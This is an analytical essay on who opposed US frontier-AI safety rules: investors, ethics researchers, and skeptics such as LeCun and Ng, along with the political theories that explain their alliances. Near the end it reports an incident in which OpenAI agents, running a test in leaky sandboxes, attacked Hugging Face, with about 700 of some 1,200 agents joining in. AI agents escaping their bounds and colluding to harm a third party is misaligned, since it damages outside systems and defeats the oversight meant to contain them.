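# Who Opposed Frontier-AI Safety Rules: The Allies, What United Them and Where They Split

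## What the opposition opposed, and how to tell who belonged to it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in practice are mostly the ones that took the most computation to train. Since 2023, legislators in the United States have proposed, and in a few cases enacted, laws meant to keep such models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Opponents of these laws included venture capitalists, developers who publish their models for anyone to download, academics, civil-liberties and free-market groups, researchers on AI ethics, and politicians whose main worry was China. Some of them thought the danger was imaginary, while others took it seriously but still disliked the laws.

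### What the rules require

Frontier-AI safety rules are legal duties imposed on developers of frontier models to prevent large-scale harm. They may require a developer to publish a safety plan, test a model for dangerous abilities before release, admit outside auditors, report serious incidents to the government, or pay for the damage if something goes badly wrong. Many of the proposals apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in arithmetic operations, so that they cover a handful of companies and exempt ordinary software firms. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. In December 2025 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was proposing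 to replace the text of her state's RAISE Act with SB 53's language.

Rules on the uses of AI differ from frontier rules. A law on hiring software applies to the employer who screens applicants with it, a privacy law to whoever collects the data, and a deepfake law to the person who makes or spreads the fake. The victims are usually identifiable, the harm comes from using AI for a particular purpose, and the size of the underlying model hardly matters. Frontier rules apply earlier, when a model is built and released, before anyone knows what its users will do with it.

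A person's view of one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to their view of the other. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian lawmakers on surveillance, where progressives and libertarians have long agreed. Surveillance is a use of AI, so their agreement on it doesn't show how either faction would vote on safety tests for frontier models.

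Opponents of frontier rules often call the people who want them "doomers". The word was originally internet slang for someone who expects civilisation to collapse. People later used it as a jibe against those who take existential risk from AI seriously, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or future. Journalists have since adopted it as shorthand, which has made it vaguer. *The AI factions* (Kate Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, links to a Politico article on the November 2026 midterm elections whose web address contains the phrase "AI doomers won". Gage relies on that article to report wins by two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. These groups were hardly "doomers" in the word's original sense, since on her account they locate the problem in who controls AI and not in the technology.

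### Two questions that come apart

In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (May 2024), the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and the technology-policy scholar Matt Perault separated "AI regulation optimists", who trust government to manage new risks, from "AI regulation skeptics", who expect new rules to protect established companies from competition. This distinction is useful, but it groups together some people with very different views. It works better to ask both whether catastrophic risk is a sound basis for law and whether developers should face binding rules, because a person can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

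Public First, a political network that backs candidates in both parties, answers yes to both questions. Gage reports that the AI developer Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. By her summary, the network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading laboratories need binding rules now.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz answered no to both in its evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into large language models. It warned against letting big AI companies build a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk", as Mehlman and Perault quote it.

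The same inquiry heard from the Open Markets Institute, a leading advocate of tougher antitrust enforcement. The institute also complained that incumbents might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks", so Mehlman and Perault count it among the skeptics of regulation. That label is odd for an organisation whose whole purpose is to subject large technology firms to stricter law. It doubts the argument from catastrophe but still wants binding rules, under competition law rather than through safety tests.

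The remaining combination, accepting the risk and resisting the rules, is the hardest to document because few organisations describe themselves that way. OpenAI comes closest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new federal agency for AI when he testified to Congress in May 2023, and AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recalls a year when companies insisted they were extremely concerned about safety and "pro-regulation". In January 2026, Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* contrasted OpenAI's current lobbying with the days when Altman came to Washington supporting broad regulation, "not trying to avoid it".

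| | Developers should face binding rules | Developers should not face binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk is a sound basis for law** | Public First (2026) | OpenAI, going by Axios on its lobbying (January 2026) |
| **Catastrophic risk is not a sound basis for law** | Open Markets Institute (evidence to the UK Parliament) | Andreessen Horowitz (evidence to the UK Parliament) |

The entries need dates because organisations change their positions. In 2023 OpenAI would have been in the same column as Public First, and its later move to the right-hand column did not require it to change its mind about the danger. Its placement is also the least certain in the table, because it rests on a reporter's passing remark and a company can oppose one bill while asking for another. Groups in the right-hand column can still support some legislation. Gage describes the political network funded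 by Andreessen Horowitz's founders as wanting one federal law that overrides state laws.

Opponents of a particular bill can come from any cell. Someone who follows the Open Markets Institute's reasoning, for example, could oppose a frontier-AI bill and then ask for more regulation than the bill's author wanted.

### What counts as evidence

Four kinds of evidence connect people to the opposition. They rank by how directly each one ties a named party to a particular text.

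The first evidence to check is a registered position on a bill. In California, committee staff list the organisations that write in for or against each measure. A group that registered against SB 1047, the state's 2024 AI safety bill, opposed the version then before the committee. The list does not give the group's reasons, and the position may no longer apply once the bill is amended. Federal lobbying reports are much weaker evidence, because filers must name the issues and bills they lobbied on but need not state which side they took. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. That sum does not measure the opposition, because Anthropic, which pays for campaigns in favour of safety rules, also lobbies. Axios noted that one of the firms Anthropic had recently hired has mostly health-care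 clients.

The next kind of evidence is a signature on an open letter, whether for or against regulation. It shows little more than that a person endorsed a text in public, because signing takes almost no effort and obliges the signer to do nothing afterwards. The best-known letter of the period came from supporters of safety rules, when AI researchers and executives called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training advanced models. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, observes that governments answered with summits and statements but few enforceable measures, and that the laboratories went on to release ever-larger models.

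A donation is better evidence than a signature of how much somebody cares, but it is less specific evidence of their position on a bill. Most of the large sums went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and candidates hold views on many subjects besides AI. Donors also do not speak for their employers. Gage, working from federal election records, lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman as $25 million donors to Leading the Future, the main network against state AI laws, but she also lists OpenAI staff among the donors to a group allied with Public First. Knowing which side donors funded also does not show what they believe. The tracker Gage uses labels PACs "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety", and the "pro-safety" label covers both people who fear catastrophe and people who mainly want to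 make the industry's money a political liability.

The weakest evidence that someone belonged to the opposition is that others borrowed their argument. This can show influence but never membership. The British report, for example, cited Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute side by side because a committee found both useful on regulatory capture, the danger that rules end up serving the firms they regulate. Mehlman and Perault present this as an example of a new alliance, but it shows only that the two organisations shared an argument. The committee could quote them together even if they had never coordinated and disapproved of each other. Similarly, a lobbyist's letter that repeats an academic's doubts about extinction does not show that the academic belonged to the opposition.

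### Two theories of unlike allies

Political economists and political scientists have long studied why groups with little in common end up on the same side. Two of their theories make predictions specific enough to test against the AI record.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explains why industries sometimes support costly regulation. When he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. The title refers to Sunday closing laws, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because the laws shut their legal competition for a day. The moral group gives politicians a reason they can state in public, and the commercial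 group supplies resources.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle made the stricter claim that lasting social regulation needs both partners, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also stressed that the commercial partner cares about the details of a rule. A bootlegger profits from a ban on Sunday sales but would lose from a ban on Sunday drinking, while a Baptist might welcome either. Yandle's favourite example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning exhaust gases, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed the advantage of cleaner western coal.

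On this theory, an alliance forms when the same text serves both a cause and somebody's income, and it comes under strain when that income changes. Yandle wrote in 1983 that this can happen because of new technology, shifts in population or in the price of labour and materials, or new information about who actually pays.

Yandle was writing about alliances in favour of rules, and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in that sense in 2023 against advocates of AI regulation. Such alliances can also oppose rules. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies the idea to a period of deregulation and concludes that the pattern is universal, although which moral arguments win depends heavily on who governs. Yandle describes how Shell left one such alliance in June 1998, the Global Climate Coalition, which was fighting the Kyoto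 protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth credited public pressure, but Yandle pointed to a Shell chairman's remark that the company was promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves, where limits on carbon would help gas compete with coal.

For AI, the theory implies that a company facing a costly duty will work beside groups that object on principle, in defense of free speech, open research or limited government. If an amendment then removes the cost, the company should go quiet or leave the coalition, while its principled allies should stay.

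The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to beliefs than to income. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality or how far government should reach. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole policy field, including how serious its problems are, what causes them, and how much to leave to markets. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the wording of a rule or the budget of a programme. An advocacy coalition, in the strict sense, consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. The coordination may be as loose as watching what an ally does and responding in a way that helps.

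Conflict holds such a coalition together. People remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". The devil shift makes allies seem more necessary and talks with the other side seem pointless.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, hypothesize that when policy core beliefs are in dispute, allies and opponents should stay much the same for a decade or so. Members of a coalition should agree more on core matters than on details, and should give up details before they admit a weakness in the core. An alliance whose members differ on the core should therefore be short-lived. Weible and Nohrstedt call the evidence mixed, with studies finding both loyalty and defection. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025),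 a review of 45 works on the framework, concludes that shared beliefs are only one of several things that make actors coordinate, along with trust and access to resources.

Applying the framework to AI also calls for caution because it was built for long-established fields, and frontier-AI policy barely existed before 2023. On new issues, many participants have not yet formed settled beliefs, and some scholars speak of "coalitions of convenience". In *New issues on the agenda*, a draft study of four Swiss policy disputes, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023) expected that when an issue creates a new policy field, people would work with those who disagree with them about as readily as with those who agree.

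The best test between the theories is an amendment that changes who pays but keeps the bill's principle. Yandle would expect commercial opponents to drop their opposition. Sabatier would expect anyone who believes that government should not direct AI development to stay opposed, and to oppose the next bill with the same allies. The predictions overlap somewhat, because one hypothesis in Sabatier's framework is that leaders of groups with a cause are less free to change position than leaders of groups with a material stake.

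### Why opponents need no common plan

Opponents of a bill only have to agree that existing law is better, whereas its supporters have to agree on a text. Opponents can therefore sign the same letter for different reasons. An investor may want no duties on developers at all, a civil-rights group may want rules on hiring software first, and a member of Congress may want the matter left to the federal government.

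Sabatier and Weible describe such a case on California's coast. Commercial and recreational fishers jointly opposed marine protected areas, but disagreement about what was causing the problem split them into separate groups within the coalition. American institutions favour alliances like this because opponents can block a major reform at many points. A California bill must get through its committees, both chambers and the governor, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

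The difficulty comes when one of the allies drafts its own law. If the investor proposes a federal statute that overrides state AI laws, the statute may also override the state hiring rules that the civil-rights group wanted, and that group then has to defend existing law.

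## AI ethics researchers reject the extinction argument but not regulation (from 2023)

The argument over frontier AI reached a wide public in March 2023, before American legislators had a frontier-AI bill to debate. That month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers who had spent years documenting harm from AI, and who wanted stricter laws for the industry, were among the first to object.

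### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) combined worries that people now usually assign to separate camps. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humans. It called on laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly stop on their own. Its longer list for legislators included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, and liability for harm that AI causes. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

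The first work they cited as evidence of AI's "profound risks to society and humanity" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four disowned the letter. Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted in a way that suited the institute's supporters. On 31 March the four published a joint reply through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded.

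Their argument began with existing harms. Companies had taken artists' work without permission, and workers who filtered the output of AI systems had developed post-traumatic stress. Immigrants faced automated surveillance at borders, and a few firms were gaining power over everyone else. None of these harms depended on a model more capable than GPT-4, so a pause on larger models would not have stopped them.

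The authors then called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They did not defend the premise implied by "distract", that concern about one danger uses up concern or political time that would otherwise go to another.

They also thought the letter's language hid who was responsible. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust chatbots too much and makes software look responsible for a company's decisions. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. For the same reason, they objected to the letter's suggestion that society would need time to adapt. They saw the race to build larger models as a series of business decisions, which the law could change.

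Two months later, a one-sentence statement gave the critics a new reason for suspicion. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Its more than 350 signers included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the laboratories that might cause the disaster.

### TESCREAL: accelerationists and safety advocates as one family

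Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered an explanation of why the same people would both build and fear such systems. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (remaking human bodies and minds with technology), extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of rapid, uncontrolled growth in machine intelligence), cosmism (spreading intelligence through space), rationalism (an online community devoted to clearer reasoning), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics).

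Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper on this thesis. They read the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting to follow funding between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics. They trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists and connect the other six movements to transhumanism. They also point to people who belong to several of the movements, a shared expectation of paradise or doom, and what they consider a shared obsession with IQ.

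Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this genealogy. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a system able to do almost any intellectual task. Engineers can test a product against its intended use, but AGI has no particular use, so such systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. This goes further than most frontier-AI bills, which would let companies build general-purpose models and require them to manage the danger.

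The thesis groups some of the fiercest opponents of AI regulation with its advocates. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022, and its followers believe nobody should restrain technological progress. Torres compared it with longtermism in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within a week. The press had described that episode as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists, but Torres called it a family dispute. Torres wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two movements would lie about an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet from both. Members of both movements want civilisation to spread into space and use far more energy, and would accept digital successors to biological humans. Guillaume Verdon, who founded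 e/acc, has agreed that the two "align on quite a few things".

Gebru and Torres also count Marc Andreessen among the billionaires who share the outlook. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. He seems not to have minded the association, though it is hard to tell whether he meant the word seriously.

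Longtermists and accelerationists may both want a galaxy of digital minds, but the small difference between them predicts where someone stands on a bill better than the larger gap between both groups and AI ethics researchers. By Torres's own account, longtermists want governments to regulate the companies trying to build AGI. Accelerationists put the danger near zero, so they see regulation as pure delay, and most are libertarians who would rather rely on many rival systems to contain a dangerous one.

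Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the “TESCREAL” label is informative. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, report a related complaint, that the label runs distinct ideas together and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second point seems right, since an estimate of risk doesn't become false because of who first worried about it. But it doesn't answer Gebru and Torres's charge that companies use the word "safety" to evade accountability, because that charge is about the companies' conduct.

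### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim spread well beyond the four authors. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* replies to. The House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although its committee would not rule out catastrophe.

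Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

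As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were correct, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
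|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the adjusted p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third study didn't reproduce this result. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they find no "consistent evidence"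 of distraction. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The claim therefore looks weak for public opinion. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, concludes from the experiments that it "simply is not true". That goes too far, because legislators and funders have to choose between risks, whereas survey participants can give every risk a ten. Committees have a fixed number of days to hear bills before a session ends, a member's staff may include only one person who follows technology, and foundations that fund research on extinction cannot spend the same money on research into hiring software. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for two years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful when the University of Zurich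 announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Testing whether fear of extinction drew legislators away from present harms would require counting hearings, bills and staff hours on each subject before and after 2023. The closest evidence is Arnold and Toner's (2024) account of Congress in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills but advanced few of them. AI forums held by Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in the technology. If fear of extinction had crowded out laws on present harms, one would expect Congress to have passed something about extinction. Members may still have spent hours on extinction that they would otherwise have given to discrimination or surveillance,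 but the larger obstacle seems to have been reluctance to regulate AI at all.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that safety advocates have their own reasons to talk about present-day harms. The study drew on earlier opinion research and tested messages on 1,063 people. It found that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, whereas warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure.

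### How companies used the argument

Industry figures did take up the contrast between speculative and present dangers. Nick Clegg of Meta said that policymakers should look past "speculative future risks" to current problems, giving the example of whether people can detect AI-generated content. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* quotes the remark and suggests that Meta may have been encouraging a quarrel among people who all want regulation. The evidence for that motive is thin, but Clegg's example is telling, because labels on synthetic media were probably among the easiest of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' demands for Meta to meet. They had also asked for disclosure of training data. Arnold and Toner quote another technology executive, who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios".

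Both men were arguing about regulation in general, and neither mentions a bill or an ethics researcher in these quotations. The quotations show companies using a similar argument, but they don't show that anyone used the ethics critique to oppose a particular safety law.

Andreessen did not use the ethics researchers' argument that present harms should come first. His 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy". Trade associations also fought bills that had little to do with extinction. According to Transformer, the Consumer Technology Association appears to have led the campaign that in 2024 killed Connecticut's AI bill, which dealt largely with discrimination by automated systems. An industry that believed present harms should come first would have had reason to support that bill. The companies were using the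 argument of the ethics researchers, the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms, while working against the kind of law those researchers wanted.

### What the ethics researchers wanted from the law

The four researchers who wrote the reply asked for binding rules on developers. Companies would have to make clear when people are seeing synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for their products' outputs. Like frontier-AI rules, these duties would apply to model developers, but without a compute threshold, so they would cover many more firms. A laboratory that guards its training data closely might well prefer publishing a safety plan to disclosing that data.

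Although the authors did not endorse the pause, they said they agreed with parts of the pause letter, including its call for watermarks. Both sides wanted liability, and both objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". The authors added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide either, and that the people most affected should have a say.

Like the Open Markets Institute, these researchers doubt the argument from catastrophe but still want binding rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a similar position. In *The AGI Mythology*, it criticises the promise of AGI more than the threat. It argues that companies keep announcing that AGI is near, which tilts debates about AI's effects on society in their favour.

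Someone who wants disclosure of training data could still find a particular safety bill too narrow to support. But Transformer reports that the ethics and safety communities both supported two concrete measures, the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The article's writer belongs to the safety community and was arguing for unity, so had a reason to stress agreement. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter calling for three American policies to address both current and future harms. The letter's title proposed "AI licensing", a stronger form of control than most later bills contained.

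### The safety researchers' reply, and proposals for common ground

Bristow and colleagues collected each camp's grievances. Safety researchers said that their critics dismissed the danger without a sound argument and resorted to insults, such as calling it a fetish or a religion. They said that AI was improving unpredictably and that nobody knew how to make its goals compatible with humanity's, so fixing only today's harms might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They also rejected the ethics researchers' claim that AI safety received more money and attention than AI ethics did.

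Bristow and colleagues find a factual disagreement behind the insults. Safety researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers consider the risk negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. Agreeing on the odds of disaster would not end the quarrel, because the two groups also rank harms differently. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

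Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for measures that each camp could support for its own reasons. Toner had been one of the OpenAI directors who lost their seats when Altman returned. Arnold and Toner recommended that the government hire more AI experts and fund better ways of measuring what AI systems can do. Independent auditors would check the companies, and a public body would oversee those auditors, as one already does for auditors of corporate accounts. Federal agencies would buy at least some AI systems only after such an audit. A public system with investigative powers would track incidents. Developers of high-stakes systems, including frontier models, would have to disclose information such as training data and test results, and the law would specify who pays for harm.

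Most of these measures produce information or assign responsibility, so people worried about biased hiring and people worried about engineered pandemics can both use them. Arnold and Toner did not propose a power to halt a model's training, which would require the two groups to agree on how dangerous the model is. A year later, California adopted narrower versions of two of Arnold and Toner's proposals, disclosure and incident reporting, in SB 53.

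## Academic skeptics of catastrophic risk (2023 to 2026)

The ethics researchers doubted that AI would wipe out humanity but wanted stricter laws for the companies building it. Several prominent computer scientists shared that doubt and thought the law should mostly leave AI models alone. In July 2024 Fortune (2024) named three of them, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, among the opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that would have made developers run safety tests on models costing more than $100 million to train. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made another skeptical case in 2025. These arguments don't depend on one another, and the events of 2025 and 2026 weakened some of them more than others.

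### LeCun: language models will not reach human-level intelligence

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI.

His technical case starts with how much data people and language models learn from. In a February 2026 speech, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he estimated that all public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a child takes in through its eyes in its first four years. He concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that a system can only plan if it can predict the effects of its actions, which he says language models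 cannot do, and that no robot can yet do what a cat can. AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is instead working on "world models", which build an internal representation of their surroundings and predict how those surroundings will change, rather than learning to predict the next word as language models do.

At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He said that only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes, and that language models are nowhere near that level.

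The second claim is the weaker one. Frontier-AI bills address outcomes such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, which software can cause without matching people at everything. LeCun himself grants that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (2026). The exception for software development is a large one because it bears on the risk of cyberattacks.

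Test results have also narrowed the technical claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle worlds whose rules the player has to work out by acting in them. People can solve all of them. In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions. Scoring that well is hard without in some sense predicting the consequences of actions. However, the puzzles are tidy and digital, while LeCun's complaint is mainly about the continuous, noisy physical world, where he can still point out that no robot matches a cat.

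He was unmoved by the agent incidents of 2026. In the best known, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them, that their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right about the engineering, but if a company could have prevented a harm with competent engineering, that is usually a reason to give it a legal duty to do so. In Seoul he said that developing AI would be safer than building jets once people set proper safety standards, but for jets, governments set those standards.

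At Sciences Po, LeCun said he expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, though not within three years. Alliancy remarked that the world models he wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about. If he is right about the technology, legislators may be watching the wrong kind of system, but they would still have reason to watch world models.

### Ng: the estimates of disaster have no empirical basis

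Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research group, and the online-course company Coursera. He made his fullest case to one of Chuck Schumer's Senate AI forums, soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he complained that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amount to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he wrote that people overestimate vivid but very unlikely disasters. He argued that AI scientists do this too, so averaging their opinions does not produce a measurement.

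He proposed listing the steps a particular catastrophe would require, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. His worked example was an AI that takes over and causes human extinction within a century.

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it | Below 1 in 100 |
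| It gains the ability to kill everyone, for example with nuclear weapons | Below 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

At that rate, this kind of extinction would happen on average about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he thought the true risk was "vanishingly small".

Breaking a disaster into steps is a sensible way to find out where people disagree. But the answer depends on three guesses, which have no more data behind them than the opinions Ng objects to. If each guess were ten times too low, the corrected result would be 1 in 10,000. The table also covers only one route to extinction, and every other route adds to the total. The steps are also not independent, since a system that can choose such a goal and hide it might also be good at getting weapons.

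The Hugging Face attack is relevant to the second step, where Ng relied on other AI systems to raise the alarm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This makes 1 in 100 look optimistic, although the agents all belonged to OpenAI and none was trying to kill anyone, so the attack didn't test whether rival systems would stop one that was. Replacing 1 in 100 with 1 in 2 and keeping the other figures the same gives an overall estimate of 1 in 200,000.

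Ng applied similar reasoning to biological weapons. He wrote that the laboratory work behind a weapon remains difficult, just as winning an Olympic medal remains difficult after ChatGPT tells someone to find a good coach and train hard. He expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would use AI to produce many cheap cures before terrorists could use it to produce a pathogen. That warning could come late, because a drug company needs years of trials to show that its product is safe and works, which a terrorist wouldn't have to do.

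The best reply to Ng's general point is that the lack of a risk estimate does not show that the risk is low, and is a reason to find out how dangerous a model is. Ng accepted much of this. He wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to work out realistic scenarios and estimate their probability. Mandatory testing and incident reports would supply evidence for those estimates, although Ng warned that burdensome reporting duties could shut out new companies.

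In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He accepted that AI poses real risks, including to cybersecurity, and called for better testing and safeguards. He had reached the same conclusion about extinction three years earlier, though perhaps with a slightly different emphasis. At that time he expected AI that finds security flaws to help defenders more than attackers, with exceptions such as a state attacking a regional bank.

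### Regulating the blender instead of the motor

Ng also argued that governments should regulate AI products rather than models, even if the risk were large. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or a guided bomb. Governments regulate those products without regulating motors, and he saw medical devices and chatbots as the equivalent products for AI. In TIME in August 2024, he wrote that SB 1047 put developers in an impossible position by making them answerable for what strangers do with a general-purpose technology. He also rejected size as a measure of danger, arguing that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a laboratory making a bioweapon.

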